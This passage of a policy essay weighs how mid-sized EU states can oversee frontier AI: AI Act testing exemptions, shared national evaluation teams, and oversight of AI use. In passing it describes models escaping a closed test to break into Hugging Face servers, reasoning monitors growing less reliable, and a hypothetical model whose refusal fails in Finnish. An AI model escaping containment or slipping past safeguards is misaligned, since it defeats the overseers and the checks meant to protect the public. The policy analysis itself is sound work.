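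The models did the damage during a test, and the AI Act mostly exempts testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Article 3(63) similarly excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from its definition of a general-purpose model. These exemptions make sense if a model in a laboratory can't hurt anyone outside it, but an agent that can get onto the internet on its own could.

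Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) therefore asks whether the Act covers such cases at all, and lawyers cited by Constantin think that the exemption puts testing out of the Commission's reach. The Commission has some arguments on its side:

- Article 55 obliges developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of a model. If all development were exempt, the first of those words would do very little. A developer could answer that the duty begins at release and only then looks back at how the model was made.
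- The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's servers were certainly real. But the Act's definition has planned trials of an AI system in mind, whereas OpenAI had planned a closed test.
- The exemption ends when a model goes on the market. If one of the two models was already on sale in the EU at the time, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption for that model than for an unreleased one.

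Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. This suggests that the company considered the Act at least somewhat relevant, although a careful legal department might report an incident without accepting that it had to. The timing also complicates the example, because the break-in happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

The Commission can partly avoid the dispute by asking what the companies have changed in their security and risk assessment. Those practices also protect models already on the market, over which the Commission has much clearer authority. If it fined a developer for the escape itself, the EU's Court of Justice would probably have to decide how far the exemption goes.

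Article 2(8) excludes pre-release testing from the whole Act. This is a weakness, but national supervision would not fix it, because a Dutch or Swedish authority has no more power over such testing than the Commission does. Other laws still apply, and a national prosecutor could investigate a break-in at a company in that country. But the prosecutor would usually have to show that someone intended the break-in, which is difficult if an engineer only meant to run a test.

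### Hungary's proposal for experts inside the laboratories

In October 2026 the government of Hungary, a country of fewer than ten million people, published an informal discussion paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team (FAST) to address this gap. The team's EU experts would join the work while developers are still building and testing a model. According to Bede (2026), they would assess risks and could intervene if necessary, even by slowing or stopping the development of a model they considered too dangerous. Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's minister for science and technology, argued for the idea again before a meeting of EU ministers in Brussels on 1 December, saying that Europe would be much more effective acting together than as separate countries.

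The plan's main attraction is timing, since experts in the building could have asked before the July test began whether the sandbox would hold a model that is good at finding software flaws. They could also compare what a developer tells the Commission with what its engineers do every day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a similar role for independent outside experts during development and testing, but Tanács thinks that companies' voluntary promises are not enough.

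Making the plan compulsory would take new law, and quite a lot of it. Legislators would have to:

- narrow or remove the exemption for testing before release;
- give EU experts the right to work on a developer's premises, see internal records and question staff, none of which Articles 91 to 93 provide for;
- create a power to halt development, because the Commission's present powers to restrict, withdraw or recall concern a model's place on the market;
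- set out the grounds for such an order, how quickly a developer could appeal, and who would pay if the experts were wrong.

If the team itself gave the orders, drafters would also have to respect EU case law that limits how much discretion the institutions can hand to a separate body. It would be simpler to let the team advise and the Commission decide.

Hungary cannot introduce such a law by itself. The Commission would have to propose it, and both the European Parliament and a qualified majority of governments in the Council would have to agree. Even then, EU officials could not exercise official powers in San Francisco without American consent. The law could instead make access for the experts a condition of selling in the EU, and the EU's leverage would again come from the size of the single market. It would also provoke Washington, whose opposition to international AI rules Virkkunen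 has acknowledged.

Staffing would be a problem too. Placing four experts at each of five developers would take twenty people, half as many as the whole safety unit has now. They would learn the trade secrets of competing companies, and after a year in the same office they might begin to see risks as their hosts do. Rotating them would help with that but would require more people. A voluntary version with one or two developers would need no change in the law and would show whether the idea works.

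### The critics and the Commission's answer

Axel Voss, a German MEP from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, thinks the Commission is too slow. After the summer's hacking incidents, he complained that its working methods did not suit such fast-changing technology and that enforcement of the AI Act was "not on the level" he wanted (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). He said this about two months after the powers began, which is early to condemn the Commission's enforcement. His complaint about working methods is harder to dismiss, because developers can release a new model in the time it takes to draft, send and evaluate a round of questions.

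Three nonprofits that work on AI policy, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made more specific demands in an open letter to EU leaders. The MEPs Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper joined them, as did researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, the signatories want the Commission to follow up its requests with every step the law allows, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want the EU to build the capacity to check what developers declare, such as how much compute they used and how their models did in evaluations, and to back an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. They argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

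The demand for verification is the most important of these. An enforcer that relies on a company's own account can punish missing paperwork but will rarely catch a false claim. Checking compute use or repeating an evaluation takes engineers and hardware, so strict enforcement would require a larger Office.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, raises a problem that extra staff would not solve. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a voluntary code of practice, which leaves them much of the decision about what counts as an adequate justification. Martino Lena's example is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI reported that monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable, but released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard. An official can check that OpenAI followed its own criteria without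 deciding whether they were good enough. Martino Lena proposes that the Office publish a list of where such judgement calls arise, so that developers would have to explain their choices in a form others can compare.

The Commission may also lack the political will to enforce the AI Act, because it also negotiates with Washington and tries to make European industry more competitive. According to Uuk's summary of a New York Times article from September, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to increase regulation, which might do economic and geopolitical harm, and limits on staff and budget had hampered enforcement. The same month, von der Leyen invited the main frontier laboratories to discuss how the EU could "support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier", as quoted in The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026). There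 is nothing wrong with such talks, but the most serious risk of leaving everything to Brussels is that no national authority could take over a case if the Commission decided that confronting an American company would be too damaging.

The EU responds that the law is strong enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or even bans, according to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026). Virkkunen told a summit in Dublin in October that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. "We stand ready to take all necessary steps," Virkkunen said, in a speech quoted by Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both statements fairly describe what the Commission is allowed to do. But critics mostly doubt that it has the staff, and perhaps the nerve, to use its powers. Listing those powers does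 not answer them, and a completed evaluation of one important model would be far more convincing.

### How a mid-sized state can strengthen the centre

A government that prefers central oversight can still use its vote to influence EU rules. Most EU laws need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Sweden has a little over 2% of the population but counts as one of 27 states, so a group of mid-sized countries counts for more toward the share of states than toward the share of population. They could use this influence to ask for a clearer rule on dangerous tests before release, with or without the rest of Hungary's plan.

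They could build on a call that the Dutch government published in September, in which the leaders of 21 countries and the Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and possibly an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). People in a country that signed it could reasonably ask their government why EU law still exempts most testing before release.

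The AI Board gives mid-sized states a smaller way to influence oversight. Ireland chaired its November meeting, where the Board endorsed new rules under which members will elect a chair for two years. The chair can keep asking the AI Office how many models it has evaluated and what it found. When the Office consults the Board about an evaluation, a representative with technical advisers at home can give useful advice on which model to evaluate.

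Money would probably make more difference. Governments must still agree unanimously on the EU's next long-term budget, which begins in 2028. A testing programme on the scale of the British institute would cost about €76 million a year. A country that provides 3% of the EU's budget would pay about €2.3 million of that, far less than the cost of a serious national laboratory. A finance ministry that refuses to fund a national institute because Brussels does the job should at least be willing to contribute to the EU programme.

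Seconded staff could arrive sooner than a new budget. The Commission already takes in national experts whose home governments keep paying their salaries. If ten countries each lent the AI Office two people who could run or check evaluations, the safety unit would grow by about half. While seconded, the experts would work for the Commission and could not pass confidential findings to their own governments. But they would return home knowing how the Office judges a developer's evidence and whom to call there in an emergency.

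A country with only six such specialists may hesitate to lend two of them, especially if it expects to need them during the next Mythos affair. It also needs to keep suitable jobs open for them. If the only posts at home are in a general IT department, they may well join a developer instead.

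## The case for sharing the work between countries

Six specialists are too few to test models for cyberattacks, biological weapons, threats to the power grid and weak safeguards in the national language, and also read incident reports. A country with six would have about one person per subject, and would lose its coverage of a subject whenever someone resigned. If five such countries divided the subjects between them, each could assign five people to one subject and the sixth to read what the other countries send, without hiring anyone new.

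A group also gets more attention than a single country. The Netherlands, Sweden, Portugal, Finland and Ireland together have about 50 million people, slightly more than Spain. A developer that dismisses a question from Portugal may take more care with the same question from all five countries, and the AI Office would find it hard to ignore five requests about one model. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, argued in November that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it (EconoTimes, *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence*). A country of ten million people is more likely to get that voice as part of a group.

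The partners can include countries outside the EU. Britain, which has far more government testers than any EU country, can join an arrangement made outside EU bodies, though one within them has more direct access to the Commission's legal powers.

### The international network and its joint tests

Governments already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they founded in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from the British institute AISI, lists ten members: the EU and nine countries (the UK, France, the US, Canada, Kenya, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Australia). France is the only EU country with its own seat.

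The network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and made the UK its coordinator, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name may have made it easier for the United States to stay. In 2025 an American standards agency told its partner scientists to remove "AI safety" from the list of skills it expected them to have. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* advises Europeans to present joint projects to the Americans as work on cybersecurity, catastrophic risk or children's safety rather than AI safety.

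Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run at least three joint tests. In the pilot, in November 2024, they tested one model, documented the method each had used, and compared how the differences affected the results. They also ran the model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to see how well the tools could work together. The network reported lessons about procedure rather than the model's scores. No country can rely on another's results without this work, because if a Japanese team gives a model ten attempts at a task and a French team gives it one, their scores aren't comparable.

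The second exercise, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) reports that Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and that Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea took part. This is probably the most useful of the three exercises for Finland or Hungary, because a shared method would let them add their own languages without designing a new test.

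In July 2025 the network published a third test, this time of AI agents. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The AI Office and two other members ran the cybersecurity part (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). So the EU's enforcer has had some practice at testing agents alongside more experienced institutes.

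All three exercises aimed to improve methods, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not rule on whether a model is safe to release. The United States is not on the published lists of participants for the second and third exercises. The network is also slow. It finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), twenty months after its founding, and guidance on agents is still to come.

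Around the same time, three members each took on a different open question, a modest division of labour. Singapore wrote about testing whole AI systems rather than models, and Canada wrote about what evaluators should publish. France wrote about what to do first when money and people are short, and a small institute could adopt its advice immediately. As AISI summarises it, the advice is to establish which decision a test could change, and to start with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile.

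### Shared laboratories and regional partners

The EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to designate one or more "Union AI testing support structures", in effect shared laboratories. Under *Article 84*, they take on the tasks that EU product law gives to its testing facilities, which include testing products for national authorities. They also give independent technical advice to those authorities, the AI Board and the Commission. According to *Recital 152*, their purpose is to "reinforce the capacities of the Member States".

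A small Czech authority could send a suspicious hiring program to a shared laboratory instead of building its own. The original Act required the Commission to designate such laboratories from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 84*, but it does not appear to have designated any, so there may be none running yet. The recital also refers to AI systems rather than models. Such a laboratory could examine a chatbot for a national authority, but it would not replace the AI Office's evaluations of the underlying model.

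Regional cooperation makes sense because neighbours share power lines, banks and sometimes languages. On 12 November 2026 the British and Norwegian governments agreed to explore closer work between Britain's AISI and AI Norway, a Norwegian government body. The two would share good practice in security and testing, and what they know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and commits the ministers only to exploring these ideas. Still, Denmark or Sweden could sign something similar within months.

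### From a Nordic appeal to the Paris Declaration

The call for mandatory testing that the Dutch government published in September began as a Nordic initiative. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the Commission had signed it at the launch on 21 September. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day later.

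Eight of the countries at the launch were EU members, and four of those were mid-sized: Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands. Sweden and Lithuania were the only Nordic and Baltic countries that did not sign, and the Netherlands signed without Belgium or Luxembourg.

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) sets out the signatories' three requests. Companies should adopt safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds. But the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing without promising a law or saying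 who would enforce it. The US, China and France, where nearly all frontier developers are based, had not signed by 22 September.

France hosted the next step, the Paris Declaration, and signed it on 9 November with the UK, Japan, Canada, Norway, Finland, the Netherlands, Bahrain and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but Google and Meta did not. Under the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format in a public repository. A Portuguese official could then look up a British or French test result without asking for it.

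Finland and the Netherlands, neither of which has a recognised institute, got the heads of two leading American developers to sign the same document as their own leaders. Neither country would likely have managed that alone. But the companies agreed to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories agreed only to explore whether a new mechanism for cooperation on serious incidents would help.

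### A permanent board, and tools for checking claims

Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI, which the open letter to EU leaders supported. The name resembles that of the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators agree on common standards. At the G7 summit in June, OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested a forum in which countries would set AI standards together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, a former central banker, compared the idea to the Financial Stability Board, according to an OpenAI executive cited in Hemmadi (2026).

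The Financial Stability Board is also a limited model for AI oversight, because it cannot fine a bank and relies on its members to apply its standards at home. The Netherlands has a seat on it, but Sweden, Ireland and Czechia do not, so an AI board with the same membership would exclude most mid-sized EU states. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the G7 should accept the companies' offer only if governments and civil society help write the standards and those standards are enforceable. Otherwise the companies would help design their own supervision and could ignore it without penalty.

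Some advocates do not want to wait for the United States. Policy experts who met in Ottawa want "middle powers", possibly led by Canada, to shape the rules, according to BetaKit's *AI experts want a middle-power coalition to set safety guardrails*. Such a coalition would be easier to assemble than one that includes the United States, but most frontier AI developers would be outside it.

Europe could also supply the technology for checking whether developers and governments keep their promises. *AI Preparedness*, by the European think tank CFG, names three kinds. Hardware tracking shows where the chips used to train models are. Secure computation lets an inspector run a check on confidential data without seeing it. Tamper-evident logs reveal whether anyone has altered a record. These tools could help with checking claims from inside a company, the part of oversight that the Commission's powers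 cover worst.

A mid-sized state with good cryptographers could develop cryptographic tools for AI oversight without having a frontier developer of its own, and rivals might trust its tools more than American or Chinese ones. CFG treats the idea as a long-term project. Developers would have to install the tools, which would probably require a law or a treaty. A tamper-evident log can show that nobody changed an entry, but developers could still leave things out of it.

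### Five countries, five subjects

Suppose the five countries named above signed an agreement to divide the work. The assignments below are invented, but they draw on real circumstances in these countries. Sweden has a high-containment laboratory for dangerous pathogens, Portugal went through the Iberian blackout of April 2025, Finland works in two national languages, and many American technology companies run their European business from Ireland.

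| Country | Subject | What it gives the others | What it needs from the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Cyberattacks | Early warning of software flaws that a model can exploit | Lists of the software their public services depend on |
| Sweden | Biological risk | A risk rating with reasons, but not the test questions or the model's answers | Security-cleared staff who can hear the details |
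| Finland | Smaller languages | Test prompts, scoring rules and examples of failed safeguards | Native speakers to translate and to judge answers |
| Portugal | Electricity grids | Tests that grid operators can run themselves | Basic facts about control equipment, and the test results |
| Ireland | Incident analysis | Regular reports on patterns, and urgent alerts | Incident reports, including companies' confidential details |

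A developer then puts a new model on sale. The Finnish team finds that the model refuses to plan a cyberattack in English but helps when asked in Finnish. It tells the Dutch team, which uses this gap to test what the model can do when it doesn't refuse, and finds that the model can break into a common program for controlling industrial equipment remotely. Portugal turns the attack into a test for grid operators. Each operator runs the test on a spare copy of its own system and reports only whether the attack worked. Meanwhile, the Irish team searches recent incident reports for the same kind of break-in.

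Within perhaps two weeks, all five governments know which equipment to disconnect or repair, and they can send the AI Office a single file of evidence. A Finnish team working alone would have found a translation problem and might have looked no further.

The agreement would work less smoothly for biology. If Sweden concludes that a model gives no real help with pathogens, the Irish government would have to act on that finding without being able to repeat the test. A country that specialises has to rely partly on other countries' judgement, which is a lot to ask on a matter of national security. Each country's sixth specialist would therefore need to know enough about all the other subjects to notice a weak test.

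*Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar scheme for the AI Office and the British institute. It sorts tasks into four levels: working jointly, coordinating separate work, keeping each other informed, and staying apart. The partners would work jointly on evaluations of models already on the market, and could recognise each other's results. They would stay apart on tests that need sensitive information or special access to a model. Where a method is uncertain, both partners would interpret the same results independently. The five countries could do this with the Swedish ratings at little cost, provided that two or three people with security clearance outside Sweden could read the underlying data.

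### Who pays, who sees the secrets and who gives the orders

Once the Dutch have published a finding, the Czech government can read it for free, so its finance ministry has a good reason to let the Dutch pay. A small group that gives each member fixed subjects makes this harder for its own members, because the others would notice if the country responsible for power grids stopped sending reports. The group could also reserve its methods, draft findings and staff exchanges for countries that contribute. But it could hardly withhold an urgent warning from a neighbour that had paid nothing, and wouldn't want to if their power grids were connected. Some free-riding is probably unavoidable, but it is tolerable if the contributors still get more than they could produce alone.

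Dependence on one another may be the more serious weakness. If a new Swedish government closed its biology team, all five countries would lose their biology expertise at once. They could require a year's notice of any closure, and have a second country keep one person trained in each field. Keeping these backups would use some of the staff time that specialising frees.

Secrecy limits sharing most where the danger is greatest. AISI reports that Canada's institute favours as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and method, but would withhold biological and cyber datasets and details of how to get around safeguards. A list of the software that five governments depend on would be very useful to an attacker. Promises of confidentiality to developers would also limit what an institute could pass on. Even classified channels are an imperfect fit, because Ireland is the only one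 of the five countries outside NATO.

Part of the answer is to send the test to whoever holds the sensitive information, so that the information itself doesn't have to be shared. In the example, Portugal receives only a yes or no from each operator, never the other countries' grid software. The country that supplies a piece of information can also keep the right to decide who else sees it, as intelligence services commonly do. These rules would cover much of the cyber and grid work, but they would help less with unreleased models, whose developers control access.

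A network also cannot order a developer to do anything, but inside the EU it doesn't need to, because the Commission can. The Commission doesn't have enough people to find every problem itself, and five teams that have checked one another's results could bring it better evidence than any one of them could alone. If the problem is in a chatbot that a developer built on its own model, each of the five national authorities can also send the AI Office a reasoned request, which the Office has to answer.

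If the Commission still did nothing, five governments would have no more legal power over the model than one. They could protect their own hospitals and power grids, and embarrass the Commission over the delay by publishing the finding, without the dangerous details, and the date they sent it to Brussels.

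## The case for overseeing the use of AI rather than its developers

A national institute, a stronger AI Office and an agreement between five countries would all be ways of trying to change what developers do. Some analysts think countries without a frontier developer should mostly stop trying to influence developers, and should instead oversee how banks, hospitals and ministries use AI and prepare for the misuse they can't prevent. A mid-sized state already has legal authority over nearly all of those organisations.

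### Leicht's argument

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made this case in January 2026 in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. His "middle powers" are roughly the advanced economies outside the United States and China. He addresses AI safety campaigners more than governments, but most of his argument applies to both.

Leicht's premise is that a state cannot constrain a developer based in another country. He concedes that the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models are its soundest part, and that the safety chapter of the code of practice is a very effective way to implement them. But he expects any developer that finds a rule too burdensome to get around it by enlisting the American government. He also thinks the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, succeeded abroad because mid-level officials could work it out while few politicians were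 paying attention. Washington now watches closely who regulates its technology companies.

Leicht thinks trying to constrain developers also has drawbacks. American opponents can dismiss AI safety as a European import, and a government that uses its influence in Washington on frontier rules has less left for its own economy and security. Governments that regulate developers may also get less access to their models. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have favoured evaluations by the British institute because it has no regulatory power. The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has linked tariff relief to changes in Europe's digital rules, although World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* cautions that public sources can't establish how much such pressure contributed to the delays in the AI Act.

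Leicht concludes that middle powers should work on how their own societies use AI and how well they withstand its misuse by others. He expects criminals to target rich countries whose governments have been slow to adopt defences, and thinks Europe's rearmament is a good opportunity to fund defensive technology. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) adds the economic argument that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

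Events since January have only partly tested Leicht's prediction about enforcement. The Commission's powers over models took effect on schedule, but it is known to have used them only to request information, which developers can easily provide. Leicht's doubts are about demands that would cost a developer a lot of money or delay a release.

The costs of trying also look different for an EU member than for a country acting alone. If the United States imposed tariffs on the EU for enforcing the Act, Portuguese exporters would face them whether or not Portugal had supported enforcement, so Portugal would save little by staying out.

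### Access before control

A related view is that access to frontier models matters more than control over them. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, treats guaranteed access as crucial. Europe could build its own frontier model or secure access to foreign ones, and the strategy focuses on the second option because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

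The European Commission shares some of this concern. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) calls access to advanced cyber capabilities a matter of technological sovereignty, because opaque processes led from abroad often determine who gets them. Experts consulted by the AI Office described weaker models as an imperfect substitute for frontier ones, according to the Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

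Simon Grimm's *Getting frontier access* reports that in late 2025 the European Commission was still using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Staff could not use closed models on private material, so they relied on outdated open-weight ones. Grimm thinks that officials who know only old models will underestimate the new ones, which would make overseeing them much harder.

Grimm also opposes making governments buy European AI. When he wrote in June, Mistral's Medium 3.5 performed worse than one of OpenAI's smallest models and cost fourteen times as much. If three large governments paid Mistral a combined $3 billion a year, the added revenue would equal about 6% of Anthropic's. Leicht worries in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that firms that can't use the best AI will become less competitive and ask for protection themselves, so protection will have to extend beyond the AI industry.

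Importing AI is also risky because a foreign government can cut off the supply. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht suggests making import deals with several suppliers and keeping weaker domestic models in reserve. For national security work, Grimm proposes that American companies install their models on computers in Europe that are disconnected from outside networks. He compares this to Trident, under which Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but relies on the United States for maintenance. The installed models would keep running if Washington blocked exports, but without updates they would be out of date within months. Britain is also an unusually close ally of the United States, and Hungary could hardly count on the same terms.

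Europe has some bargaining power because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. However, the Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* finds that geopolitical sensitivities limit how far Europe can use this monopoly. Hardly any other mid-sized state has anything comparable.

The need for access can also get in the way of oversight. Grimm wants AI security institutes to obtain access to frontier models for their governments' armies and security agencies, because the institutes already deal with the developers. That would give an institute another reason to soften its reports on a developer. A government that follows this advice should have different people obtain access and write the reports.

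### Contracts, supervisors and incident reports

Procurement is an easy place to begin because a ministry can put conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Japanese guideline that gives officials check sheets for buying generative AI. The guideline requires testing, a check before release and another after a major update of the model. The repeat check is worth copying because a supplier may change the model long after the ministry signs the contract. New South Wales, an Australian state of about 8.5 million people, makes its agencies ask whether a system can be shut down without resistance and whether it shows signs of deception.

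A mid-sized state is a small customer, though. Germany's federal government spends about €4 billion a year on all its IT, according to Grimm, and Czechia or Portugal would spend far less. OpenAI won't retrain a model to win a Portuguese contract, but the local firm that builds the product might switch to a different model.

Financial supervisors can do more because they already have power over the banks they supervise. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have qualified outsiders review the cybersecurity of their AI suppliers every year. This is formally only guidance, but a bank that ignores it risks its licence. Although a Czech supervisor can't inspect Anthropic's offices, it can tell a bank not to depend on a supplier that won't provide the evidence for such a review.

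Health and energy regulators could use their authority in the same way. A health regulator could require a hospital to test a diagnostic program on its own patients' records and show that its doctors can still work if the supplier cuts off access. For power grids, an energy regulator could borrow from India's 2025 guidelines, under which a human has to approve critical actions before an AI system takes them.

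None of these rules binds an attacker, so the programme also needs cyber defence. CFG recommends AI-powered defences across critical infrastructure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* explains that the plan has ENISA issue guidance on AI-enabled attacks. The models that help attackers can also help defenders find flaws and fix them. Grimm notes that they found vulnerabilities in Apple's operating systems and in OpenBSD, free software that thousands of people had already searched for flaws. Old government software is probably less secure. The Commission thinks that even open-weight models can already improve Europe's defences, so a national cybersecurity agency could start scanning public systems without a special deal with any developer, though it would need enough engineers to fix the flaws it found.

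Finally, organisations that use AI would report serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues check whether reporting provisions specify who receives the report, what triggers it, when it is due and what happens if nobody sends it. Of the 27 provisions they found, only three specify both a deadline and a consequence. Two are in EU law and apply to providers. The third requires Brazilian courts to report incidents with generative AI within 72 hours.

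Many governments reuse reporting channels from other fields, which is quick but leaves gaps. If a bank's AI wrongly rejected thousands of loan applications, the bank might not have to report it unless there was also a data breach, outage or suspicious transaction. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority avoided part of this problem by telling firms to report suspicions that arise from deepfakes or other generative AI. A mid-sized state could add similar requirements to its own channels. It would also need someone to compare the reports and spot failures that show up only across several models or users. Schwab and colleagues found no body with that job in their sample.

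### What twenty jurisdictions have done

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions that, by their definition, have no frontier developer. The twenty include the EU, France, Germany, the UK, Singapore and Nigeria, but no mid-sized EU member. Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills for provisions on general-purpose AI. The search covered systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a result. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

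They found 382 provisions in 101 documents. Only 85 (22%) are in binding law, and the EU and Brazil account for more than half of those. Ten jurisdictions have no binding provisions of their own. Of 31 public bodies set up specifically for AI, four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan office that has so far only been proposed in a bill.

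The 22% is a share of passages, so a duty on every frontier developer can count as much as a minor rule for courts. The study also leaves out defence and national security, and it records what documents require rather than what people do. An expert told the researchers, for example, that recipients of ministry guidance in Japan understand it to mean "obey".

Schwab and colleagues use these results to answer Leicht. Most of what these governments have adopted concerns procurement, public administration, online platforms and financial firms, so the researchers think the governments have already made the change he recommends. Of 127 prohibitions, 90 target a use of AI and only 24 target a capability.

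This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks middle powers have mostly legislated against developers, but a less convincing one to Leicht's practical proposals. He wants countries to be able to withstand an attack, and counting provisions can't show whether a hospital has fixed its software. Much of the work also seems to remain, since by the researchers' own count 56% of the prohibitions don't specify who would detect a breach.

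Schwab and colleagues also propose a different remedy from Leicht's. Many governments have built bodies that can evaluate models, but almost none has given those bodies the authority to act on the results. Schwab and colleagues think each country could grant that authority without waiting for an international agreement. Inside the EU, the nearest equivalent would be a reliable way to get a national body's findings to the AI Office.

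### More paperwork or a different model

The case for overseeing use is stronger if rules for developers change only their documents. The GDPR affected companies worldwide because they rebuilt their data systems for Europe and had no good reason to keep a weaker version elsewhere. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) examines whether the AI Act could repeat it. One condition for the effect is "non-divisibility", meaning a company can't easily follow different standards in different markets.

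In an April 2026 article that Schwab and colleagues summarise, Joel Christoph argues that AI compliance is divisible. A developer can sell the same model everywhere but give Europeans a full set of risk assessments and other customers the minimum. Preparing separate documents costs very little compared with training the model. Europe then gets more paperwork but the same model as everyone else. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, because requirements to reduce their risks might eventually force developers to change the models themselves, if the EU spells out those requirements early enough.

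Christoph (2026) still thinks the paperwork could be valuable. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* proposes that the AI Office require a standard summary of every evaluation, covering the version tested, the access the testers had, how they drew out the model's abilities and the dangers they looked for. A regulator in Tokyo, or a small team in Lisbon that received the summary, could then judge the test without repeating it. Christoph warns that Europe's requirements could become "an expensive island" without a common format.

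Schwab and colleagues also cite an opposing argument by Iradukunda, who wrote in 2025 that the safety measures in the code of practice apply to the model rather than to the products built on it. Customising a model for each market is expensive, so companies that sign the code would follow its measures everywhere.

Which of them is right probably depends on the measure. A developer can write a risk report for one market, or turn on a filter for users in one country. It can't protect a model's parameters from theft only for Europeans, and training a separate European version would rarely be profitable. But the code is voluntary, and the Digital Omnibus removed the Commission's power to give such codes general validity. Iradukunda's argument therefore covers only developers that choose to sign.

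### What rules on use cannot reach

The main objection to overseeing only use is that training determines a model's dangerous capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. Schwab and colleagues point out that no single application reveals them all. Testers can look for a capability before release, but regulators can enforce a ban on a harmful use only after someone has broken it. A bank may follow every rule on AI and still lose its customers' money to a criminal using the same model.

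Leicht's side can answer that the damage also depends on the target. Once a hospital has repaired a flaw, a model that can exploit it poses little threat there, whoever trained the model. Acting against one developer may also achieve less than it seems to. When the American government forced Anthropic to suspend its most capable models in June, the company said the vulnerability at issue could already be reproduced in rival systems, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*.

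This answer works fairly well for cyberattacks, but biological weapons are harder to defend against. A country can stockpile masks and watch for outbreaks, but it can't protect its population as quickly as it can patch software, so it depends much more on the developer's safeguards. Rules on use offer even less protection when a model escapes during development; a hospital's procurement contract, for example, would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in.

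Leicht could still argue that a country should spend its effort where it has influence, even if the greater danger lies elsewhere. That argument is persuasive for Chile or Switzerland. But Sweden and Czechia belong to the EU, whose binding duties on developers are the most complete in the sample. They can put most of their own staff into protecting hospitals, banks and power grids and still vote for a stronger AI Office.

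Good oversight of use would also give that office better evidence. If three Irish hospitals report the same failure in products from three suppliers, and all three products run on one model, the fault may well be in the model. The Irish authorities could then report to Brussels a pattern of failures that the developer's tests had missed.

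## How much money and compute testing takes

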